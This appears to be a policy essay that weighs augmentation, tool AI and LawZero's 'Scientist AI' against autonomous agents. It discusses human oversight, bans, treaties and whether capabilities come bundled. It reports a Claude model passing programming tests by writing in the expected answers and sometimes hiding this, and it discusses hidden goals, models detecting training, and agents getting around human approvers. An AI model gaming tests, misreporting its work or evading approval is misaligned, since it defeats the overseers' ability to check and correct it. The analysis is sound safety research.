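Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. In this scenario, the machines already in use keep improving at their historical rate but take over no new tasks. At least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 disappears. They estimate that productivity in 2023 would have been about 12 percent higher than in 1950, instead of 140 percent higher.

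Better machines can't make up for this because the tasks people still do are weak links. As the automated tasks become cheaper, they account for a shrinking share of the economy. Capital's share of business income, which was actually 42 percent in 2023, falls almost to zero, and further improvements to the machines then hardly matter.

The 87 percent figure depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell for seven decades. If businesses had automated at half the rate that ChatGPT estimated, the same method would guarantee a loss of only about 3 percent (again the author's calculation). Jones and Tonetti also assume that inventors would have kept improving the same machines at the same speed, but some would have looked for ways to help people with the remaining tasks.

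Even if the figure is right, it counts against only the strictest form of augmentation. The freeze would have ruled out the radiologist's scan reader and the accountant's spreadsheet, which can make workers more productive by automating part of their jobs. The calculation also doesn't measure the new kinds of work that Acemoglu and colleagues value most, because the model treats them as new ways to do old tasks. By their account, more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that didn't exist in 1940. A country could therefore automate many tasks and still keep most people employed, but it couldn't expect normal growth without automating tasks.

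### When people become the bottleneck

Augmentation leaves decisions to people, so it runs into the bottleneck of slow human decisions that Growiec and Prettner describe. If people's decisions take up a tenth of the time a project needs, and AI does everything else instantly, the project finishes ten times as fast. That would be an enormous gain, but it would happen only once, because no further improvement in AI could speed up the project.

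An early version of this bottleneck has appeared at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Each employee produced more code, and sales staff closed more deals. But even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and the whole week if the agents' output doubled. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they increasingly supervise work they haven't read.

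In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, who then promoted a form of the game in which people play with help from computers. At a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. They won largely because they knew which program to consult and when to trust it. Since then, chess programs have become so strong that a player who overrules one usually chooses a worse move.

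In chess, human help remained useful for years after machines overtook the best player, and then it lost nearly all its value. Chess is unusually easy for machines because the rules are fixed and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A doctor, however, has to find out what a patient wants, and a judge has to weigh conflicting aims. People may remain useful in such work for much longer, but the experiments on human-AI teams suggest that whether they help with a particular task depends on whether they know something the AI doesn't.

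### What augmentation does to catastrophic risk

Augmentation reduces the risk of losing control of AI if a person actually makes each important decision before it is carried out. A system with dangerous goals would then have to deceive that person or wait for them to make a mistake. The team experiments give reason to doubt how well people would do this, but they measured average accuracy, and safety depends more on whether a person catches the rare disastrous error. A check that makes ordinary decisions slightly worse could still be worth having, but not if the person only skims the output.

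The bargaining power Brynjolfsson describes may be just as important. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a strong reason to listen to them. If people remain necessary to the economy, they are less likely to gradually lose their influence, even if AI gives most of the advice.

Augmentation does much less to prevent misuse, and may make it worse. The customer-support assistant helped beginners most because it gave them part of what the experts knew. In biology, the same effect could give a malicious beginner some of the skill needed to make a weapon. Keeping a human in control of the AI would not prevent this, because the person in control would be the one who intends harm.

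Augmenting workers also doesn't require a safer model. When Anthropic compared conversations that used the same class of model, Sonnet, users gave it more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat. Acemoglu and colleagues describe pro-worker AI as a different way to use existing technology. One of their examples is an assistant that helps cleaners with disabilities plan their work, which they guess uses similar technology to the app through which Amazon directs and dismisses delivery drivers. Taxes and grants could encourage the better use, but the model would still be available for the worse one. These policies would make models safer only if they also reduced investment in more capable and autonomous systems.

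Augmentation can probably deliver faster growth, though not explosive growth. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models an economy in which AI augments some tasks, automates others and creates new ones. When growth is up to about twice the normal rate, or roughly 4 percent a year, wages hold steady or rise and unemployment stays within its historical range. Knowledge workers lose out only in much faster scenarios. In the earlier example, an option with 4 percent growth was worth using only if it carried less than two fifths of general AI's risk. Even if augmentation removed all danger of losing control, it would fail that test if the remaining risk, from misuse, made up more than two fifths of general AI's total.

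## Tool AI and the case for keeping people in charge

A stricter policy than taxes and grants for augmentation would be to build AI only as a tool, so that a person has to make every important decision.

The usual form of the proposal comes from Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky (2012) set it out in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that hoped to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) with goals friendly to humanity. He thought the charity had overlooked a safer option.

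His example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, such as the chance of reaching the airport on time. A tool then shows a person that action, its likely effects and some good alternatives, whereas an agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can have the program explain the action instead of taking it.

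He argued that a general AI running as a tool could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent, because a program that only displays its results has no reason to trick anyone. He also expected advanced AI to take this form, since nearly all software at the time did. Critics doubt that a very capable system would stay passive. Even if it did, people would have to choose it over an agent.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

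Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, replaces Karnofsky's two categories with three properties. Autonomy is how independently a system acts, generality is how many kinds of task it can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. Aguirre thinks a system with only one of these properties is fairly easy to manage. For example, an auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent, and AlphaGo is highly intelligent but only at the game of Go.

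Systems with two of the three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre expects them to need a lot of care. He would prohibit systems that are high in all three, at least until someone can show that people can control them. People are effective because they combine all three, and a machine that did the same could replace them altogether.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Place in the scheme |
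| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | Superhuman at one task | One property, so fairly easy to manage |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | Good at driving | Narrow, so ordinary vehicle regulation applies |
| Chatbot that only answers | Low | High | Expert in many subjects | Two properties, so it needs care |
| Coding agent in late 2026 | High once a person sets the goal | High | Expert at much software work | Close to the prohibited combination |

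Coding agents are the hardest to classify. Aguirre's table lists advanced coding assistants as tools, which was reasonable in early 2025. The agents of 2026 open files, run programs and work for hours without help. People also use them for work other than coding, such as writing articles. They still fall short of Aguirre's full AGI, which would do roughly all intellectual work at or above expert level. But in less than two years, a product he classed as a tool has come close to the combination he wants to prohibit.

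Aguirre concedes in a footnote that greatly increasing any one of the properties tends to increase the others. He adds that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. This is a serious problem for a policy that relies on keeping the properties separate. The scheme is a good guide to which systems deserve the most concern, but it would be hard to turn into a law.

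Aguirre also requires a tool to be under meaningful human control. People must make the key decisions, and any freedom the system has to act must come with a guarantee that includes a numerical chance of failure and a justification for that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already provide such guarantees. Aguirre hopes mathematical proofs will eventually provide them for AI, though in 2025 proofs covered only short programs and simple properties.

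He would also let people combine many limited components into a capable system, as long as they can follow what it does. This approach draws on Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which presents general intelligence as a collection of AI services instead of a single agent.

### What tools could deliver

Aguirre claims that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. He quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought that even if companies never trained a model larger than GPT-4, the existing ones could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". Aguirre also points out that some of the most capable systems are narrow and took little computation to train. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4.

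He admits that curing all diseases would take longer with tool AI, and that this is a real drawback. But he argues that new medicines would be of little use if AI led to a global war or the collapse of society. He also thinks almost everyone would still get the benefits of AGI if humanity waited until it was safe, though this is much less comforting to someone who is seriously ill now.

Webb's remark is an informed guess rather than a model's result, and it could describe growth of 3 percent or 10 percent. Still, Aguirre's claim is more plausible than the claim that narrow AI alone would be enough. He would allow general systems that only answer questions, and such a system could read everything known about Alzheimer's disease and suggest the next experiment. Tools might therefore provide much of the medical gain that narrow systems can't, but they could not provide sustained explosive growth,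 which requires machines to do nearly all the work.

### What approval costs

Even if tools could do all this, customers might still prefer agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, argues that people want results and accept advice only as a substitute. A traveller wants to get to the destination without driving, and an investor wants profits rather than excellent tips.

A person who approves each step also limits how fast the work can go. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. If people account for a share h of the time, and the machines become m times faster at the rest, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

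1/(h + (1-h)/m)

Suppose an insurance claim takes ten hours, of which a person spends five making decisions and a computer spends five on everything else. If the computer becomes ten times faster, the claim takes five and a half hours. Even if the computer took no time at all, the claim would still take five hours, so the process can never go more than twice as fast. If the person spent only one of the original ten hours, the limit would be ten times as fast.

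Better machines also give companies more reason to remove the person. At the start, removing the person would cut the time for each claim from ten hours to five. Once the computer is ten times faster, removing the person would cut it from five and a half hours to half an hour, an elevenfold improvement. Gwern expects companies to accept this trade even if the agent is worse than the person in other ways.

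In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, too fast for a firm to have people check many of the trades. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software malfunctioned. With so few people involved in each decision, such a fault is hard to find before the losses mount.

This argument is much weaker for medicine. Suppose a drug spends six years in trials and approval, and human review of the AI's recommendations adds two months. Skipping that review would get the drug to patients less than 3 percent sooner.

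Human approval also costs the whole economy less than it costs a trading firm. The table uses the earlier model, in which cognitive work makes up a third of all costs, and assumes that machines do their part of that work instantly. Work that finishes twice as fast counts as twice as productive. (The calculation is the author's own.)

| People's share of the time in cognitive work | Largest possible speed-up | Gain in total output if σ is 0.5 | Gain if σ is 0.3 |
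| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 2 times | 20% | 14% |
| A tenth | 10 times | 43% | 19% |
| None | Unlimited | 50% | 19% |

If people take up a tenth of the time, society gets nearly all the benefit of unlimited cognitive work, because physical work then limits the economy. With σ at 0.5, the 43 percent gain also exceeds the 31 percent gain over ten years that led the cautious society in the earlier example to give up general AI. But the tools' risk would still need to be only a tenth of general AI's.

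The result changes if robots can also do the physical work. Human approval would then be the only weak link left, and it would limit output however good the machines became. So keeping people in charge gives up little growth as long as the gains are ordinary, but it rules out explosive growth.

The table also shows why companies can't be expected to keep people in charge voluntarily. With σ at 0.3, removing the last tenth of human time adds almost nothing to total output. But an insurer that removed it could settle claims almost instantly and take customers from its slower rivals. If a law required all insurers to keep a person involved, none would lose business to a domestic competitor for doing so.

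People can also save time by approving less often. If a task has 100 steps, and each takes the machine one minute and a person another minute to approve, approvals take half the time, so a faster machine could at most double the overall speed. If the person instead spends five minutes checking the plan and five checking the finished work, a faster machine could make the task up to eleven times as fast. But nobody would see the steps in between, and a check at the end can't undo a payment or recover deleted files. It would make more sense to require approval for the actions that are hard to reverse.

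Approval can also become a formality. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that the pressure was leading the remaining pilots to rubber-stamp decisions. Something similar could happen in offices like Anthropic's, where employees already supervise work they haven't read.

### Agents in 2026

The market has moved in the direction Gwern predicted. The leading companies sell general models as agents and use them heavily themselves. Aguirre anticipated this, writing in 2025 that general AI had mostly been tool-like because it wasn't yet competent enough for anyone to trust it with complex actions. People's use of tool-like AI at the time was therefore weak evidence that they preferred it to agents.

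A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012 had described the same pattern on a small scale. He would write a program to answer a question and, once its answers were reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible. This is a sensible way to run a computer network, but it also means that the more reliable a tool is, the more likely people are to turn it into an agent.

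Karnofsky was wrong about which kind of system would become normal, but his point about engineering has held up fairly well. In a typical coding agent, the model writes out each proposed action, and separate software carries it out. That software can wait for a person's approval first. Many agents could therefore run as tools after a change of settings, though with a lot of waiting. Companies have some reason to accept the delays, since OpenAI has published cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in October 2026.

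### Rules for a market that already has agents

Aguirre acknowledges that withdrawing a system once it has spread is extremely difficult. His fastest remedy is to make agents more expensive through legal liability. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be liable for any harm, even without proof of carelessness. Developers who could show that their system was weak, narrow or passive would face only the ordinary rules.

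Suppose an agent earns a company $1 million a year more than a tool would, but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $200 million of damage. Under Aguirre's liability rule, the company would expect to pay $2 million a year in damages, so it should choose the tool. The rule works when a company can pay for the damage, but no company could pay for a pandemic. A company would go bankrupt whether a disaster cost $1 trillion or $100 trillion, so liability gives it no more reason to avoid the larger one. Aguirre accepts that liability is unsuited to risks on that scale, so he also proposes licences, criminal penalties in some cases and limits on computing power.

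A ban on agents would be hard to enforce, because the same model can be a tool or an agent. Regulators could inspect the few companies that run the largest models on their own servers. But anyone who downloads an open model can add software that turns it into an agent.

Most proposals to ban superintelligence avoid this problem by prohibiting systems more capable than today's. More than 130,000 people have signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded and runs. The statement calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* instead proposes controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education.

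The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would exempt safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

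These limits would leave a lot of room for narrow AI. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took roughly 2 × 10^20 calculations, a fiftieth of the level at which developers would need approval. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, or 20 times the maximum. However, the limits depend on computation and not on what a model can do, so a very large model of living cells might need one of the exceptions.

The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues note that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^27 calculations today, the maximum Aguirre proposes, would need 10^24 in a little over six years. But general and narrow AI share many methods, so the restrictions would probably slow medical AI too. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up some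 benefits.

The treaty would also leave today's agents in place. It would stop them from becoming much more capable, but people would not regain the decisions they have already handed over. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would be far more intrusive.

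In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on superintelligence that might cover systems already on the market. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching human abilities is a low bar for superintelligence, and a strict regulator could decide that the best general models of 2026 already meet it.

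The summary doesn't explicitly exempt narrow AI, though AlphaFold clearly doesn't match people across a broad range of tasks. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the bill would also ban systems with warning signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to help design chemical or biological weapons. A narrow program that designs medicines might have that ability, because it could also design poisons.

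The bill doesn't protect tools in general either. Its definition covers ability and breadth but doesn't require autonomy, so it could outlaw a highly capable system that only answers questions, which Aguirre would allow. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

A more modest rule would have a better chance of working. Governments could allow agents but require a person to approve a short list of actions that are dangerous or hard to undo, such as ordering synthetic DNA or changing the controls of a power grid. The delays would be small, and competitors under the same law would all face them. The rule would help against accidents and hasty delegation, but it would be much less reliable against a capable agent trying to get around the approver.

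## Whether a highly capable system can be built without goals

An AI system that had nothing to gain by deceiving people would be much easier to supervise. Some researchers hope to build one that keeps improving its understanding of the world but has no goals of its own. If they succeed, society could have much of the benefit of very capable AI without the danger that the system itself seeks control.

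Here, a system has a goal if it selects its outputs to bring about particular outcomes. By that definition a thermostat has a goal, but a thermometer doesn't, because it only reports the temperature. Could a system that only reports understand biology or economics as well as any agent?

### Learning by acting

Gwern doubts that a highly capable system can be built without goals. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that, besides being in demand, agents will be more intelligent than tools, because learning involves choices. A system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, how much computation to spend on each question and which experiment to run next.

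Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 temperature settings at which a reaction works. She needs nearly 1,000 tests if she has to plan them all in advance, but only ten if she can choose each one after seeing the last result, because she can start in the middle and rule out half the remaining settings with each test. The gains are usually smaller, but Gwern cites experimental designs that adapt as results come in and gain 50 percent or more over naive ones.

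Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can imitate a tool by only answering questions, so it does as well as the tool when acting doesn't help and can do better when it does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time to benefit from exploring. It also compares only the best possible systems, so it doesn't show which kind is easier to train or safer to use.

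Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include "attention", the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input. A network can do that without having preferences about the world. A few lines of ordinary code could also run the chemist's search. Gwern therefore makes a strong case that some part of a system has to make choices, but a much weaker case that the part that models the world needs goals.

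### How goals might appear anyway

Even a system that never acts might lead people to turn it into an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to eliminate malaria with the money and staff available. In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong points out that the tool may be the most powerful resource its owner has, so the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This may not be obvious to the owner, because the plan could be a long list of reasonable steps that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or that leaves people consulting it about everything.

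A tool told to do a limited job and stop can still suggest a plan that involves creating an agent. One commenter objected that such a tool would have no reason to create an agent that carries on, but the tool can stop once it has suggested the plan. Armstrong's argument shows how a ranking of plans could favour agents, but it doesn't show that the tool has goals. Someone still has to accept the plan, and companies now build agents without a machine suggesting it.

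Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect drives to appear in the system itself. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and so can't simply decide to make them docile. They also argue that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and that longer tasks require more initiative. One of their examples is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating.

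Developers had rewarded that model for results. Such cases are good evidence that rewarding results can produce unwanted behaviour, but they don't show that every way of training a capable system will produce it.

Imitation is another possible source of goals. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could imitate an agent. People write to persuade, sell or deceive, so a model that learns to continue their writing also learns how they pursue goals.

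### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wants to remove both sources. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would help with research, check the actions of agents and help people build even smarter AI more safely. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

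*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, divides agency into three pillars. Affordances are the actions open to a system, goal-directedness is its tendency to prefer some outcomes to others, and intelligence is its ability to learn and reason. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A weighing scale has almost no affordances because it can only display a weight. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Generality, one of Aguirre's three properties, isn't one of these pillars, so a Scientist AI could be an expert in everything.

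The first step, which LawZero calls contextualization, is to label the training data. Software would turn "the Earth is flat" into a record that a particular website made that claim on a particular date. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven results would count as facts. If many more flat-Earth posts appeared online, an ordinary model might start to repeat the claim, but a Scientist AI should learn more only about the people who post it.

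LawZero would then train a neural network, the predictor, to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. When a source makes a claim, the predictor has to treat the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why the source made it. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability you get by starting with a preference for simple explanations and updating on all the data. Another component proposes explanations for the predictor to score. These proposals can be creative or even misleading, because the predictor can assign them a low probability.

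The most important rule, which LawZero calls consequence invariance, is that training must never depend on the effects of the system's predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazil footballer who predicts that the team will lose the World Cup, then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A predictor that learns only from a fixed set of past data gets no reward for influencing events this way. The rule excludes standard reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and developers reward it for the results.

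Finally, ordinary software releases or withholds each answer based on the predictor's estimate of how much the answer would raise the odds of a harm the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 30 percent chance that its answer would lead to harm, so the software withholds it.

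### What the safety case proves

In July 2026, LawZero announced a formal argument that this design is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a predictor as dangerous if using it would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, even with the guardrail in place.

They sort all possible predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

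chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The dangerous share in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands can't be higher. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion. These numbers are invented, because nobody can calculate R or C directly.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and a harm that requires 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, only one in 10^20,000 makes all 10,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends on it. If a single flaw, such as trusting anything that sounds like medical advice, caused all 10,000 errors,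 one predictor in 100 would make them all.

They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if whatever helps a network learn also helps it scheme. In these terms, Yudkowsky and Soares believe C is large. Their examples are weak evidence for this, because they involve the kind of training Bengio's rule excludes. But nobody has shown that C is small either, so the theorem mainly clarifies what LawZero still has to demonstrate.

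Bengio and colleagues also point out a gap in consequence invariance. Under their formal definition, swapping two futures that were equally likely beforehand must make no difference. In one of their examples, published predictions can nudge a number up or down a scale. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer just as strongly towards -5. It could still steer the number to zero, because swapping plus and minus leaves zero unchanged.

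The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of it. It also assumes that the ideal predictor would be safe behind its guardrail. That could be false if the data didn't reveal a hazard, or if many answers that were each acceptable added up to serious harm. The predictor might also encode knowledge that it can't express in words. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, but withholding a warning could still cause harm.

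### What exists so far

LawZero has published much more theory than evidence. The July paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

An experiment described on LawZero's research page used ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity at one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. This suggests that models might be able to detect when they are in training, which is a reason for concern about ordinary AI. The experiment did not test the Scientist AI.

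In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Patriquin (2026) reported in July that LawZero had about 40 staff and hadn't settled on a product. Its immediate goal was to build a guardrail for other companies' models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero needed to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

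### Forecasts that change the outcome

A predictor without goals can still influence the world. Suppose a trusted system forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. If it publishes 5 percent, most savers stay calm and the chance really is 5 percent, but if it publishes 90 percent, many panic and the chance really is 90 percent. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second will probably cause the bank to fail.

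LawZero would ask the predictor only conditional questions, such as how likely a run would be if the system published a forecast of 90 percent. Each question has its own correct answer, so favoring one figure over another would not make the predictor more accurate. Separate software then chooses which figure to publish, using a rule that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits least about the future, while Bengio and colleagues would let the software choose the safer one.

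This largely resolves the worry about hidden goals, provided the predictor answers the conditional questions correctly. Fornasiere and colleagues call that an open problem. It is hard because nobody can observe what would have happened after a forecast that the system never published.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Like other tools, a predictor can easily be turned into an agent. A short program can use it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then carry out the one most likely to succeed. When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours raised this in an April 2026 interview, Bengio agreed that it was possible. Once LawZero has built the guardrail, he wants it to build such an agent itself, with the same kind of safety guarantees.

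Searching through many actions makes the predictor's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose it wrongly rates one harmful action in 10,000 as safe. A person who asks about a single harmful action will almost certainly get the right answer, but an agent that checks 100,000 of them will find about ten that pass. Bengio compares this problem to jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get past a chatbot's safeguards. As part of his solution, the predictor would estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject questions it can't answer reliably. That should help if the estimates are accurate, but the July paper doesn't extend the guarantee to agents.

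Even if LawZero keeps goals out of the network, people can supply them from outside. This would help a careful developer, because the goals would be in readable code instead of hidden among billions of numbers, but a malicious developer could give the agent a harmful goal. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that LawZero would have to restrict access. They think a public version could be safe if it answered only factual questions and none about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug.

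### Performance against ordinary models

A safe predictor will do little to reduce risk if developers keep choosing more capable agents. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, predicts that a system that can't explore will always lag behind those that can. It also notes that observation alone often can't distinguish cause from correlation. For example, people who carry lighters get lung cancer more often, but lighters don't cause it.

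A Scientist AI could learn a lot about causes from experiments that people have already done. But when two theories fit the existing data equally well, it would give weight to both instead of looking for an experiment to decide between them, so somebody else would have to choose the experiment. That wouldn't slow medical research much, since a trial takes years anyway, but it would slow software research much more, since an agent can run many experiments in a day.

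LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the design as having no trade-off between accuracy and safety. But the accuracy argument holds only with enough data and computing power, and it doesn't compare a Scientist AI with an ordinary model that costs the same to train. Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor could use the same data and network designs as a language model and, in principle, keep all the information needed to predict the next word. Governments might reasonably require companies to use it if it needed 50 percent more computation than a language model, but few companies could afford to use it if it needed 100 times as much.

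A Scientist AI could be useful as a guardrail long before it matches the best agents, because recognising a harmful action is often easier than inventing one. But agents may learn to design harmful plans that look safe, so a guardrail whose capabilities fall too far behind theirs will start to miss the most dangerous plans.

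## General capability as the common source of gains and dangers

Even a guardrail needs a lot of general ability to keep up with the agents it checks, and that ability may be where both the gains and the dangers come from. The strongest argument for the bundling claim has four premises:

1. Abilities rise together in general AI models, so a developer who improves one improves the rest.
2. The largest gains need reasoning, planning and long independent work.
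3. The gravest dangers need the same abilities.
4. Nobody can remove the dangerous part of such a model without losing the useful part.

If all four are true, a company can't build an AI that cures Alzheimer's disease without building one that could also shut down a power grid.

### How closely abilities move together

Researchers test whether abilities rise together by comparing many models on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI. Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as a coding test and a mathematics test.

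Larger samples give similar results. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 591 models on twelve tests, with an average correlation of 0.73. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explains 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

Even with these correlations, a model can be better at some kinds of task than others. A correlation of 0.68 means that a model's rank on one kind of test accounts for a little under half of the variation in its rank on another. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes 90 percent of the variation on five benchmarks to one factor, but also reports almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge. Researchers also disagree about how many separate abilities there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model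 evaluations* (2026) discusses a study that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and *One Capability or Many?* cites another that found eight factors.

Much of the correlation between scores probably arises because, as Epoch AI points out, newer models with more training computation do better in general. Older children likewise have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies, but a child doesn't need bigger feet to learn new words. The scores come from models built by companies trying to improve everything at once, so they don't show what would happen if a company wanted a model that was excellent at chemistry and bad at hacking.

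The usual benchmarks also barely cover the most dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's general index of AI capability included almost no hacking tests, so Epoch added 34 to build a separate index, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was similar in overall ability to an American model from December 2025 and in hacking ability to one from February 2026. The two-month gap suggests that hacking ability follows general ability fairly closely, though not exactly.

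### What the largest gains need

Sustained explosive growth needs machines that can do almost any work, including planning and long independent projects. The case is less clear for medicine, but evidence from 2026 made it more likely that the largest medical gains also need general ability.

Gene therapy uses harmless viruses to carry genes into cells. Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this task, but the model did better than specialised protein models by reasoning alone. This is evidence against the idea that such predictions are best left to narrow systems, although shell assembly is the easiest trait of this kind to predict.

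A later version, Mythos 5.1, designed proteins that attach to targets in the body, which is the first step towards many drugs. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, across 12 targets, nearly half of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent, and two outside organisations tested the designs experimentally. But the model used open-source programs for designing and folding proteins, so narrow AI still did part of the work.

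An AI's ability to work independently for long periods matters most in software and office jobs. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, outperformed the company's earlier models by a wider margin on longer and more complex tasks. The largest medical gains may need a general system's reasoning, but there is much less evidence that they need its autonomy, because human approval of its work delays drug research only slightly.

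### Hacking as a by-product of coding

The best evidence that dangerous abilities come from useful ones is Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements made the model better at fixing security flaws.

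The change was sudden. Anthropic's previous model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers without security training could ask it to find a serious flaw overnight and have a working attack by morning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks.

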